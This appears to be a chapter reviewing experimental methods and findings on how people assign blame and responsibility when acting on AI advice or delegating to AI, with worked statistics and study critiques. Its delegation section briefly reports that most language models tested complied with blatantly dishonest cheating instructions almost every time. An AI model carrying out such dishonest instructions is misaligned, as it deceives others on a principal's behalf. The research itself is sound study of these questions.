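Experiments can study factual questions, such as whether people would blame the judge for the burglary defendant's two months in jail and whether she would feel responsible. They can't answer the moral question of whether she deserves blame. Researchers use written cases, mock juries, simulated decisions and games for real money. These methods don't all measure the same thing, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers got it.

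### Written cases

Much of the evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written cases that researchers vary between conditions. A study of the burglary case might go like this:

1. The researchers write a story about the judge, the advice and what happened afterwards.
2. They write a second version that changes one detail, such as whether the advice came from software or a court officer.
3. They assign each participant to one version at random.
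4. Participants rate how much blame the judge deserves, for example from 1 to 7.
5. The researchers compare the average ratings.

Participants are randomly assigned to read one version of a vignette, so a clear difference between the average judgments is probably due to the detail that changed. Vignettes are cheap and can be fairly realistic. For their bail experiments, Lima and colleagues randomly selected 100 cases from the records of 7,214 real defendants, balancing the sample by recommendation and later offences.

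A common problem is that participants read "responsible" as "caused". Someone who rates the judge 6 out of 7 for responsibility may mean only that her decision put the man in jail. Lima and colleagues avoided this by using a separate statement for each kind of responsibility, for example that the judge should justify her decision or compensate those harmed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses separate questions for causality, blame and foreseeability. This lets a participant say that someone helped cause a harm but deserves no blame for it.

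In their later study of rejected job applicants and hospital patients, Lima and colleagues deliberately left "blame" undefined. They argued that a definition would have biased the answers and made the study a test of how well people could follow it. This makes sense for a study of ordinary intuitions, but two people who both answer 5 may mean different things. The same person may also mean one thing when blaming a judge and another when blaming software. Asking separately about blame, in ordinary language, and about causation would solve part of the problem.

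Participants may also fail to notice the detail that changed, or not believe it. Lima and colleagues tried and failed to vary how autonomous an AI system seemed. If they had not checked for this, they might have concluded that autonomy has no effect on blame, even though they had not tested it.

Some researchers show every version to every participant. This makes comparisons more precise, because researchers can compare ratings from the same person, but it creates order effects. A participant who has just given the judge a 4 for following a court officer may give her another 4 for following software, to be consistent. Researchers can randomise the order and check whether it mattered, or analyse only each person's first answer.

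### Mock juries

In a mock jury, participants read or watch a summary of a trial, receive instructions about the law, reach a verdict and sometimes set damages. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so a mock jury on AI advice is more likely to consider a case against a doctor, such as a radiologist who rejected a correct warning from software.

The legal instructions require jurors to decide whether the radiologist met the standard of care, which is a more specific judgment than a general rating of responsibility. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* points out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so ordinary people's views also matter here in their own right.

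Many mock jury studies leave out deliberation, which makes them vignette studies in which participants give a verdict. After a day of deliberation, twelve jurors may reach a decision that their first votes would not have predicted. Including deliberation requires many more participants, because jurors who talk to each other no longer give independent answers. A researcher who puts 240 people into juries of twelve gets only 20 independent verdicts.

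A lay sample suits a study of jurors, though people who sign up for online studies may differ from those who serve on juries. It is less suitable for a study of how judges or doctors see their own responsibility, because most members of the public have never had to set bail for dozens of defendants in a morning and don't know what colleagues would think of a judge who ignored a risk score.

### Simulated decisions

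Participants can also make a decision themselves instead of judging someone else's. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 trials, participants decided whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians. After an AI agent gave its opinion, participants could repeat or reverse their decision, and then chose whether to fire a missile. They rated their confidence before and after the agent's opinion.

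In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, the AI agent's opinions were random, but participants did not know this. The study could therefore measure the agent's influence separately from its accuracy, by comparing how often people reversed their decisions when it disagreed with them and when it agreed. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and participants reported taking the task seriously. The researchers say they did not intend to model how the military identifies targets.

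*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* gave military cadets a similar role, and Faas and colleagues used a drone simulation to study pseudo-choices. Such tasks can record what people do and how they feel immediately afterwards. But participants know that nobody will die. Some may be more reckless than they would be in real life, while others may be more principled because they lose nothing by it.

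*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises earlier work for using short interactions and dilemmas with only two options. Courts rarely have only two options either. A judge can often release a defendant with a curfew, and an experiment that offers only release or detention can't show whether AI advice would have led her to choose that.

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. Suppose the judge first thinks that the burglary defendant has a 40% chance of being arrested again. The software says 70%, and she settles on 55%. Her weight of advice is:

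**(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5**

She moved halfway towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. It would be negative if she had moved away from the advice and above 1 if she had gone past it. The formula divides by zero if her first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, a small change can produce an extreme value. If she starts at 69, hears 70 and ends at 71, her weight of advice is 2, although she barely changed her mind.

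An average weight of advice of 0.5 can describe a group in which everybody compromises, or one in which half the people ignore the advice and the other half copy it. These groups would need different training. Weight of advice also measures only how much the advice influenced an estimate, not whether the estimate improved. If 40% was the better estimate, the judge made hers worse. Some people would revise their estimate after a second look anyway, so a good study includes a group that gets a second look but no advice.

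### Games with real money

Economists try to avoid imaginary stakes by paying participants according to their choices. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave people $10 to divide and let them involve ChatGPT, which made the experiment longer. Someone who accepts the delay presumably gets something from involving ChatGPT, possibly a feeling of being less responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026) replaced the usual hypothetical dilemma with a real donation that participants could decide on themselves or delegate.

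Researchers can also put a price on punishment, as Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, did:

1. People and GPT-4 wrote advice recommending either a selfish or a generous choice.
2. Other participants read some of this advice, or none, and chose between 100 points for themselves and a split of 60 for themselves and 40 for a carbon-offset charity.
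3. A third group of 633 evaluators learned what kind of advice each decision-maker had received, who or what had written it, and what the decision-maker had chosen. They never saw the wording.
4. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

Paying to punish someone is better evidence of disapproval than a rating on a scale, but the stakes were still small. A hundred points were worth £4, so the harshest punishment cost an evaluator 80p, and only one evaluator in ten had a choice carried out. The evaluators also rated selfish people as more responsible when they had followed AI advice than when they had followed human advice, but did not spend significantly more to punish them. Both measures could be accurate, because judging someone responsible is different from deciding to pay to punish them.

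### The trembling-hand game

In most of these games, people get the outcome they choose, so their intentions and the outcomes always match. But a judge who releases a defendant accepts some risk that he will commit a burglary, without choosing whether he does. If he commits one, an onlooker who blames her may be reacting to her decision or to her bad luck.

Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, used dice to separate intention from outcome. Player 1 divides $10 by choosing one of three dice to roll. The first die gives Player 1 all the money on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, splits it equally on a 5, and gives it all to Player 2 on a 6. The second die usually produces an equal split, and the third is usually generous to Player 2. The choice of die shows what Player 1 wanted, but any die can produce any outcome.

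Player 2 can then add or subtract up to $9 from Player 1's payoff, at no cost. Before learning what happened, Player 2 commits to a response to each of the nine combinations of die and outcome. The experimenters carry out only one response in ten and tell both players this in advance, so that Player 1 has little reason to fake generosity.

Thirty pairs played this version. On average, a selfish outcome lowered Player 2's response by $4.29 compared with an equal split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair die. Eleven of the Player 2s responded to the outcome alone, fourteen to both outcome and intention, and none to intention alone. The other five added $9 whatever happened.

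Player 2 might simply have wanted to even out the money. To test this, the researchers had another thirty pairs play with a single die that gave all three outcomes equal chances, so Player 1 had no control. A selfish outcome still lowered the response, but by $2.17 instead of $4.29, so evening out the money explains about half of the effect. The remaining $2.12 appeared only when Player 1 had some influence over the result, even if they had tried to be fair. In a third group, Player 1 chose the split directly, and a selfish choice lowered the response by $5.77, almost exactly the sum of the effects of intention and outcome.

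This is strong evidence that people punish bad luck when someone had partial control. It is weaker evidence about how onlookers react, because Player 2 had just lost the money. Player 2 also paid nothing to punish, and intentions outside the experiment are harder to see than a choice of die. *To Punish or to Leave* used a version with two dice in which some participants could punish their partner and others could decide whether to play with the same partner again. The researchers expected the decision to play again to depend only on intention, which is a better guide than the outcome to what a partner will do next. Voters might likewise be furious with a judge after an unlucky release but still want to keep her.

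In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?*, presented in 2026, Merz and Terrucha used the game in an online experiment to compare human and AI decision-makers with good or bad intentions and fair or unfair outcomes. In their preliminary results, punishment depended mainly on outcomes, and intentions had only a marginal effect for human decision-makers. When the outcome was unintended, whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

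The abstract contains no figures, so the lack of a significant difference could mean that people treated humans and AI alike or that the sample was too small to detect a difference. It is also unclear what taking money from an AI means to participants, since the AI can't spend it. The AI took the place of a human decision-maker, so the result does not directly apply to a human judge advised by one.

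### Intentional binding

Some researchers want to know whether people who act on AI advice have a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects. Researchers can ask people how much control they felt, but people may give the answer that seems respectable. Sense of agency might also show up in how people perceive time.

When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press seems later and the tone earlier than when each happens alone. The interval between them therefore feels shorter, an effect known as intentional binding. Many researchers treat a shorter felt interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. If the interval felt longer when people obeyed software than when they chose freely, these researchers would infer that obedience had weakened people's sense of agency.

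*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) illustrates the measurement. In the first experiment, 26 people in virtual reality pressed a red button, heard a tone 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds later, and typed how long the interval had felt. In other trials, they watched a recorded virtual hand press the button or saw the button go down by itself. Estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when people pressed the button themselves, 335 when the recorded hand pressed it, and 308 when it went down by itself.

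Researchers disagree about whether intention makes the interval feel shorter. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes early evidence on both sides. When magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement, the interval felt longer, which suggests that intention matters. But the shortening also disappeared when people believed that one event had not caused the other, so it may come from perceiving any cause, human or not.

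*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) found equally strong binding with and without an intentional action. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that participants' estimates in that study had drifted towards the middle of the range, which can hide differences. When they grouped trials by length to reduce the drift, they found stronger binding for people's own actions. They then went back to the original random order and still could not reproduce the earlier result.

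*No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments mixed intention with other possible causes of the compression. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) raise a related problem with the usual comparison between acting and doing nothing. A difference between these conditions could come from moving a finger rather than from agency.

Binding also doesn't reliably match what people report. In some experiments, people working with an artificial partner said they felt less in control but showed stronger binding. Until researchers can explain such results, binding is too uncertain to use as the only measure of agency. It is even less suitable as a measure of moral responsibility, because a drone operator could feel sure that he pressed the button and still believe that whoever picked the target should answer for the deaths.

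### A study of the bail case

Suppose researchers want to know whether the source of advice changes how much onlookers blame a judge for ignoring it. They could write a vignette in which the judge releases a defendant who then burgles a shop. The adviser is either an AI system or a court officer, and the judge either follows the advice or overrides it. Each participant reads one of the four resulting versions.

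In all four versions, the judge makes the same decision and the same shop loses the same money. The researchers vary the advice instead, so the adviser recommends release in the "follows" versions and detention in the "overrides" versions. If the advice were always "detain", every judge who overrode it would also have released someone, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people blamed her for overriding the advice or for the release.

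The adviser should have the same file and the same record of accuracy in every version. After a question to check that they remember who gave the advice and what it was, participants rate the judge's blame from 1 to 7 and answer a separate question about whether she caused the burglary. Suppose the average blame ratings, which are invented, are these:

| Adviser | Judge follows | Judge overrides | Increase |
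|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Human | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The interaction is the difference between the two increases, 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so overriding adds 0.3 points more blame when the advice came from an AI.

A study with fewer conditions would miss this. Overriding advice adds 0.9 points of blame even when the adviser is human. If the researchers had tested only AI advice, they would have found an increase of 1.2 points and might have attributed all of it to the public expecting judges to obey software. If they had tested only judges who follow advice, they would have found slightly less blame with an AI than with a human adviser, and if they had tested only judges who override it, slightly more. Averaged over the judge's choices, the ratings are 4.6 for AI advice and 4.55 for human advice, which would suggest that the adviser hardly matters.

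Real studies find such patterns. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants rated how much a driver seemed like a moral agent. AI drivers averaged 3.06 and human drivers 3.52. When the driver followed a moral rule, the ratings were nearly the same, 2.80 for AI and 2.68 for humans. The gap came from utilitarian decisions, which aim at the best overall outcome. For these, AI drivers averaged 3.30 and humans 4.34. The interaction is (4.34 − 2.68) − (3.30 − 2.80) = 1.16. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes a study in which participants had no general preference for AI or human judgments, and their acceptance depended on what each had judged.

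The bail study would still cover only one kind of mistake. In its "overrides" versions, the judge ignores a warning that turns out to be right, and people may blame her for that whatever they think of AI. In a second story, she could jail a man who loses his job before someone else confesses to the burglary. If people also blame her more for overriding advice to release him when the adviser is an AI, the effect is probably not limited to mistakes that lead to crime.

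### How many participants are enough

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With two groups of n people and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference they can detect with 80% power is roughly:

**2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations**

With 24 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 × √(2/24), or about 0.8 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. If blame ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference is 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, which is large for a change of adviser.

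Small experiments will usually miss smaller effects. If the real difference is 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 24 people per group has only about a 10% chance of detecting it. If the study does detect the difference, it will overestimate it, because the measured difference has to be nearly 0.6 standard deviations to count as significant. A surprising result from a small experiment can therefore greatly overstate the size of an effect even when the direction is right.

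Detecting an interaction takes even more people because it combines the uncertainty of four averages. With the same standard deviation of 1.5, the interaction of 0.3 points is 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 784 people per version, or 3,136 in total. Few studies of AI advice are close to this size.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by testing the two increases separately. With 20 people per version, the increase of 1.2 for AI advice would be significant and the increase of 0.9 for human advice would not. These results would not show that the increases differ, so they would not support the conclusion that overriding matters only when the adviser is an AI. Testing the 0.3 difference directly would make this obvious.

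### When "no significant difference" means "equal"

Suppose that 24 people read about a judge who follows an AI and 24 others read about a judge who follows a court officer, and the groups' average blame ratings are 4.0 and 4.1. The difference is not significant, but with the same standard deviation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.0. The study is therefore compatible with a difference of nearly a whole point in either direction, and doesn't show that people blame the two judges equally.

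Researchers need an equivalence test to support a claim of equality. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as half a point, preferably before collecting data. They then test whether they can rule out both a difference of +0.5 or more and one of −0.5 or less. If they can, the averages are equivalent for practical purposes. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. The small study fails this test, so it supports neither a difference nor equality.

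Leib and colleagues have much better evidence for their result that the source of advice did not affect punishment. For people who acted selfishly after selfish advice, the difference in punishment between AI and human advice had a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.30 points on the 20-point scale. They chose their sample size to detect a difference of one point. If smaller differences don't matter, the two kinds of advice had equivalent effects on punishment, but the interval does not rule out a difference of a quarter of a point.

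In their bail study, Lima and colleagues found no significant difference in how people assigned blame, liability and causal responsibility to AI and human agents, and concluded that people ascribe them "equally" to both. With 200 participants per experiment, they had more data than the small study. But whether "equally" is justified should still depend on the width of the confidence intervals, not on the lack of a significant result.

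Wiesing and Zimmermann instead used the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They took a factor above 3 as substantial evidence for a difference and one below 0.3 as substantial evidence against it, and they kept recruiting participants until the factor passed one of these thresholds. A factor between the two counts as inconclusive, which is a more accurate description than a null result.

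### Language models as participants

Recruiting 3,136 people is expensive, and a language model can answer that many vignettes in an afternoon, so researchers have considered using models in place of people. The 2026 kidney studies by Hosseini and colleagues and by Dickerson and colleagues compared models with people directly, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Models and people agreed closely about patients' responsibility for their own behaviour but disagreed sharply about fault. The agreement on responsibility therefore doesn't show that models can replace participants, because without the human data nobody could have known which of the models' answers to believe.

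Experiments depend more on differences between conditions than on averages, and models can get those differences wrong too. For example, a study with simulated participants would have found a large effect of whether patients could have known about the risk, but this effect hardly exists in humans.

Models' answers also vary too little, so a power calculation based on them would underestimate the sample size needed. If simulated blame ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 and real ratings had one of 1.5, the interaction of 0.3 would look like 0.6 standard deviations, and 88 people per version would seem to be enough. A real study of that size would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the interaction.

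Running the model more often gives a more precise estimate of its answers, but doesn't make them a better measure of what people think. Order effects also remain, since the models in the kidney study answered differently when each question was asked in a new conversation. A model's training data may also describe the trembling-hand game, so the model could repeat the published result and appear to replicate it.

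The best argument for simulated participants is that they could supplement real ones. Training one model on people's past choices made it better at predicting their other choices. Researchers could also use a modest human sample to correct a larger set of simulated answers. This might work where the model's errors are stable, but researchers would have to check that for each new question, including any about a new kind of AI adviser.

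For now, language models are more useful for preparing an experiment than as participants in it. Researchers can use a model to find flaws in their vignettes, such as a vignette that omits whether the judge read the file, or two versions that should differ only in the adviser but also differ in other ways. A model can't replace evaluators who pay to punish, because it has no money to lose, and its answers aren't evidence of how a judge feels after sending someone to jail.

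## How decision-makers judge their own responsibility

A judge who jails the burglary defendant on bad advice may feel terrible about it or hardly think about it, but neither reaction settles whether she deserves blame. Dr Berg, who accepted a wrong result without looking at the scan, might wrongly feel blameless because the software made the mistake. Dr Amin might wrongly blame herself for years, though she had no way to check her result.

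Feelings of responsibility are worth studying because they probably affect what people do next. For example, a judge who feels that the software has already decided may not bother to open the case file. In most of the research, people rate how responsible they feel. Their ratings depend a good deal on the task, especially on whether they took advice and then decided or handed the decision over.

### Six options or one

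Faas and colleagues analysed data from 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short flight videos. Thirty seconds into each flight, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

One group could choose from all six actions. For the other three groups, the software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. The software always left a correct action available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", and with matching statements about the system and its developer.

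People with one selectable action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Losing all choice had a large effect. Based on the reported test statistic, the number of options accounts for about 36% of the variation in participants' ranked answers. People with one option also saw themselves less as a cause of the crash and felt they had known less about what would happen.

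Their lower ratings do not mean they were less responsible than the others. Nobody in any group could have prevented the last crash, so nobody was to blame for it under the control condition. People with six useless options could do no more to prevent it than people with one, but they felt more responsible. How responsible people felt seems to have depended on the number of options on the screen rather than on whether they could save the drone.

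Participants may also have had other crashes in mind, because the statement mentioned only "the crash of the drone". Those with several options made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so they had lost drones that a better choice would have saved. Those with one option had usually seen the software's choice work until the last flight, when the only action it allowed failed, so they had a decent reason to blame the software. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from who made the earlier mistakes.

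Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But cutting the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve decisions. Only the group with no choice made better decisions, and that was the group that felt less responsible. If people feel responsible whenever they can choose between buttons, a court could also keep its judges feeling responsible by offering them a choice that gives them no control over who goes to jail.

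### Whether participants treated the AI as a moral agent

According to the abstract of the drone study, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results section reports that they did (p < .01), with a significant difference between people who had one option and people who had six. Only ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed the same. The effect on ratings of the AI amounted to about 4% of the variation in ranked answers, much smaller than the effect on people's ratings of their own responsibility. The results section does not report whether ratings of the AI rose or fell.

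This editing problem affects how the results can be interpreted. If people rated the AI as more responsible when it left them no choice, they attributed to it some of the responsibility they no longer felt themselves. If their ratings of the AI stayed the same, they felt less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible. That would be a responsibility gap in people's judgments, whether or not one exists in fact.

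Faas and colleagues found that participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible. They take this as a sign that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, something that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for what it does. They worry that a person who sees an AI this way might assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account.

The ratings are weak evidence for this worry, though the worry itself is reasonable. Participants judged the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", which does not contain the word "moral", so they may have read "responsible" as "caused". Software that greys out five of six actions is plainly one cause of what happens next. The questionnaire asked about blame and punishment only for the participants, not for the system.

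Participants in Lima and colleagues' hospital study disagreed about whether blaming a machine makes sense, and participants in the drone study may have disagreed too. Some may have seen the AI as a moral agent and others as a faulty part. Researchers could find out by asking participants whether the system should have known better or owes anyone an apology, and then asking the same questions about a jammed rudder.

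### Cadets with an aggressive or a cautious AI

The AI in the drone experiment removed options, whereas a decision-support system usually leaves them open and recommends one. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* reports an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators and had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. Only some trials posed a moral conflict.

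The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. The researchers measured the cadets' sense of agency implicitly, an approach that includes methods such as intentional binding, and asked them directly about responsibility. The cadets' implicit sense of agency rose in morally difficult trials, but they reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI.

Implicit agency was higher in hard trials than in easy ones, while stated responsibility was lower when cadets worked with an AI than when they worked without one. Because these are different comparisons, they do not show that the cadets felt more in control than they admitted. A cadet might press the button with more attention whenever civilians are nearby, with or without an AI, and also think that the AI deserves some of the credit or blame for each decision.

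The two results would not contradict each other even if they came from the same comparison, because sense of agency and moral responsibility are different things. The hard trials may also have made cadets more alert, which could affect how they perceive time without affecting their moral views.

The fall in stated responsibility also has several possible explanations. Cadets might have used the AI as an excuse. This explanation would have to apply to the conservative AI too, which is possible because a cadet who holds fire can be criticised for letting the enemy escape. Or cadets may have described the situation accurately, since the AI did influence their decisions and could reasonably be counted as a partial cause. That would not reduce a cadet's blame if he could see the civilians for himself and fired anyway.

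### Advice that changes choices but not feelings

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) measured whether advice changed people's decisions and whether it made them feel less responsible for those decisions. In the first of four studies, 1,168 people, mostly students, read nine dilemmas. One group got advice that they believed came from ChatGPT, another got the same words presented as a quotation from a moral expert, and a control group got no advice. After each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt for it from 1 to 7.

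Some of the advice was utilitarian, and some was deontological, which means it appealed to moral rules that hold even when breaking them would have better results. In Wolff's statistical model, deontological advice raised the chance that a typical participant chose the rule-based option from about 42% without advice to 56% with the AI's advice and 57% with the expert's. Utilitarian advice from either source had no significant effect.

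Advice had little effect on how responsible people felt. Wolff reports that it lowered felt responsibility only in the easy dilemmas, which were non-moral choices such as whether to take a train or a bus. This result is uncertain because the coefficient in the model is positive (0.377), which would normally mean that felt responsibility rose. In the difficult dilemmas, where lives were at stake, advice had no significant effect on felt responsibility. A second study used twenty everyday dilemmas and again found that advice influenced choices but did not significantly change how responsible people felt.

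AI and human advice remained about equally persuasive when Wolff made the test harder. In a third study, 361 people received advice from both sources at once. When the two conflicted, participants followed each about half the time. In a fourth, people made a decision before they saw any advice, and opposing advice from either source often led them to change it.

A judge could therefore follow a risk score and still feel that the decision was entirely her own. That would be good for her sense of duty, but asking her would not reveal how much the software influences her, because she would sincerely say that it doesn't. In the comparison of AI and human advisers, ChatGPT also wrote the advice attributed to the human expert, so the comparison shows only that the label made little difference. The results may not apply to a real colleague, who could argue back and would later remember what the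 judge had decided.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

If feeling responsible makes people more careful, a hospital might improve diagnoses by telling its doctors that they are responsible. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this with licensed doctors in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed the attention checks, 24 in each group.

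The doctors diagnosed ten written cases, half easy and half difficult. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw one from ChatGPT with its reasons, and could change their answer if the two disagreed. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), describes what each group read about responsibility. One group read that they alone were responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences. Another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI system. A "dynamic" group saw cues about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, and the control group read nothing about responsibility.

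| Group | Correct diagnoses | Difference from control in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | | 15 points |
| Sole responsibility | 60% | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 50% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 38 points |
| Cue at disagreement | 72% | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 4 points |

Telling doctors that they alone were responsible made no detectable difference. They probably believed it already, and they could not be sued because the patients were fictional. Telling them that they shared responsibility with the AI may have hurt their performance. The drop in accuracy was not quite significant (P = .07), but their confidence matched their accuracy much less well than in the control group.

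Liu and Wu suggest that the doctors who shared responsibility felt less accountable and so took less care, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The closest thing they measured was credit for the diagnoses, and those results do not fit the explanation well. Doctors in the "shared" group were less inclined to take all the credit, but so were doctors in the "cue" group, who were the most accurate. Credit isn't the same as responsibility, though, and people may be more willing to share one than the other.

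A simpler explanation for the cue's success is that it reminded doctors to look again. Doctors in the "shared" and "cue" groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and initial accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the doctors who saw the cue seem to have been better at judging when to change. A reminder would help with that even if it never mentioned responsibility. The trial's ISRCTN entry describes the cue as "prompting active verification and reconsideration". To separate the effect of the reminder from that of responsibility, the trial would have needed another group that saw only a message such as "Please check this case again".

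The measured effect is also probably an overestimate, because the groups were so small. The cue improved accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations, or one and a quarter more correct answers out of ten. The whole session took about ten minutes, including a questionnaire, so doctors spent less than a minute on each case on average. Liu and Wu add that doctors might start to ignore such cues once they see them every day. Judges with heavy caseloads would probably start to ignore them too.

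### Handing the decision over

Someone who takes advice still makes the decision, while someone who delegates hands it over. The judge takes advice when she reads the score of 7, thinks about it and signs the order. If she instead sets the software to keep the jail below 300 people and lets it issue the orders, she has delegated, and she may never learn the burglary defendant's name. A judge who approves every recommendation without reading it is formally taking advice but is close to delegating.

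Research on cheating provides the clearest evidence that people behave worse when they delegate. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan and Nils Köbis discuss experiments they and their colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, people rolled a die and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 5% cheated when they reported the number themselves, about 25% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it, and more than 80% when they only had to set the machine a goal, such as maximising profit.

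Rahwan thinks that delegation lowers people's own moral accountability, and that a vague goal gives them plausible deniability. People who chose to delegate cheated about as much as people who had to, so the result probably doesn't come simply from dishonest people preferring machines.

The 80% figure is harder to interpret than the 5%. Someone who reports a six after rolling a two knows she is lying, but someone who picks "maximise profit" may be hoping the machine will lie for her, or may not have thought about how it would carry out the instruction. Rahwan similarly points out that an audit record of the instruction would not show which was true. Köbis mentions follow-up research in which people were less likely to choose a setting called "maximise cheating" than one called "maximise profit", so at least some people respond to having the dishonesty spelled out.

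A human go-between can also refuse, which returns the responsibility to the person who asked. When people received blatantly dishonest instructions in these studies, only 25–40% of them complied fully. In the die-roll task, three of the four language models that the researchers tested complied in 98% of cases.

Other experiments offered people an AI they did not need. In the sharing game by Tontrup and Sprigman, about 35% of the people who had $10 to divide chose to involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. They gave significantly less than people who did not use it. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it.

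Generous people were significantly more likely than selfish people to choose to involve the AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if those who involved it gave less because they were more selfish to begin with. It fits the idea that AI is most attractive to people who would otherwise feel guilty about keeping the money, because people who don't mind keeping it don't need the help.

### Reasons for letting an AI choose

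People also delegate when they have nothing to gain financially. In two experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, Hüholt (2026) asked 5,639 participants to choose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would pay for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it. Depending on their group, the delegate was an AI or another person.

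In the first experiment, 17% of participants delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. In the second, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Participants who delegated felt less responsible, particularly those who delegated to an AI. However, participants chose whether to delegate, so some who did may have felt less responsible from the start.

The reasons people gave in the first experiment cast some doubt on the idea that they use AI mainly to get rid of responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to an AI. But many more people delegated to the AI, so this reason was about equally common in the two groups, given by 12 of the 400 people who could delegate to a person and 13 of the 400 who could delegate to an AI. The difference in delegation came mostly from people who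 believed the AI would make a better decision. Thirty people gave that reason for choosing the AI, and one gave it for choosing the person.

Hüholt suspects that this belief is partly an excuse. In the second experiment, some participants faced a decision about a real donation and others a hypothetical one. When the donation was real, people thought more highly of the AI's moral abilities and delegated to it more often (29.7% compared with 25.9%), while delegation to humans fell. Since the AI was the same in both cases, people may have raised their opinion of it because they wanted to avoid making the decision themselves. This is plausible, but people might also think harder about who would decide best when real children would benefit.

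Most people in these experiments made the decision themselves. About half delegated in the cheating research when they had the choice, around a third involved ChatGPT in the sharing game, and fewer than that delegated the donation. Rahwan reports that about 75% of people who had tried both delegating and not delegating said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future. Some people, but far from all, seem tempted to offload responsibility, and this probably depends on what they stand to gain.

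### A larger share next to an AI

Other research suggests that working with an AI can make people take on more responsibility. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, that used stories about a two-member team processing loan applications at a bank. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault.

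Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. In some studies they imagined being on the team, and in others they judged an employee in the story.

| Study | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 3 | participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

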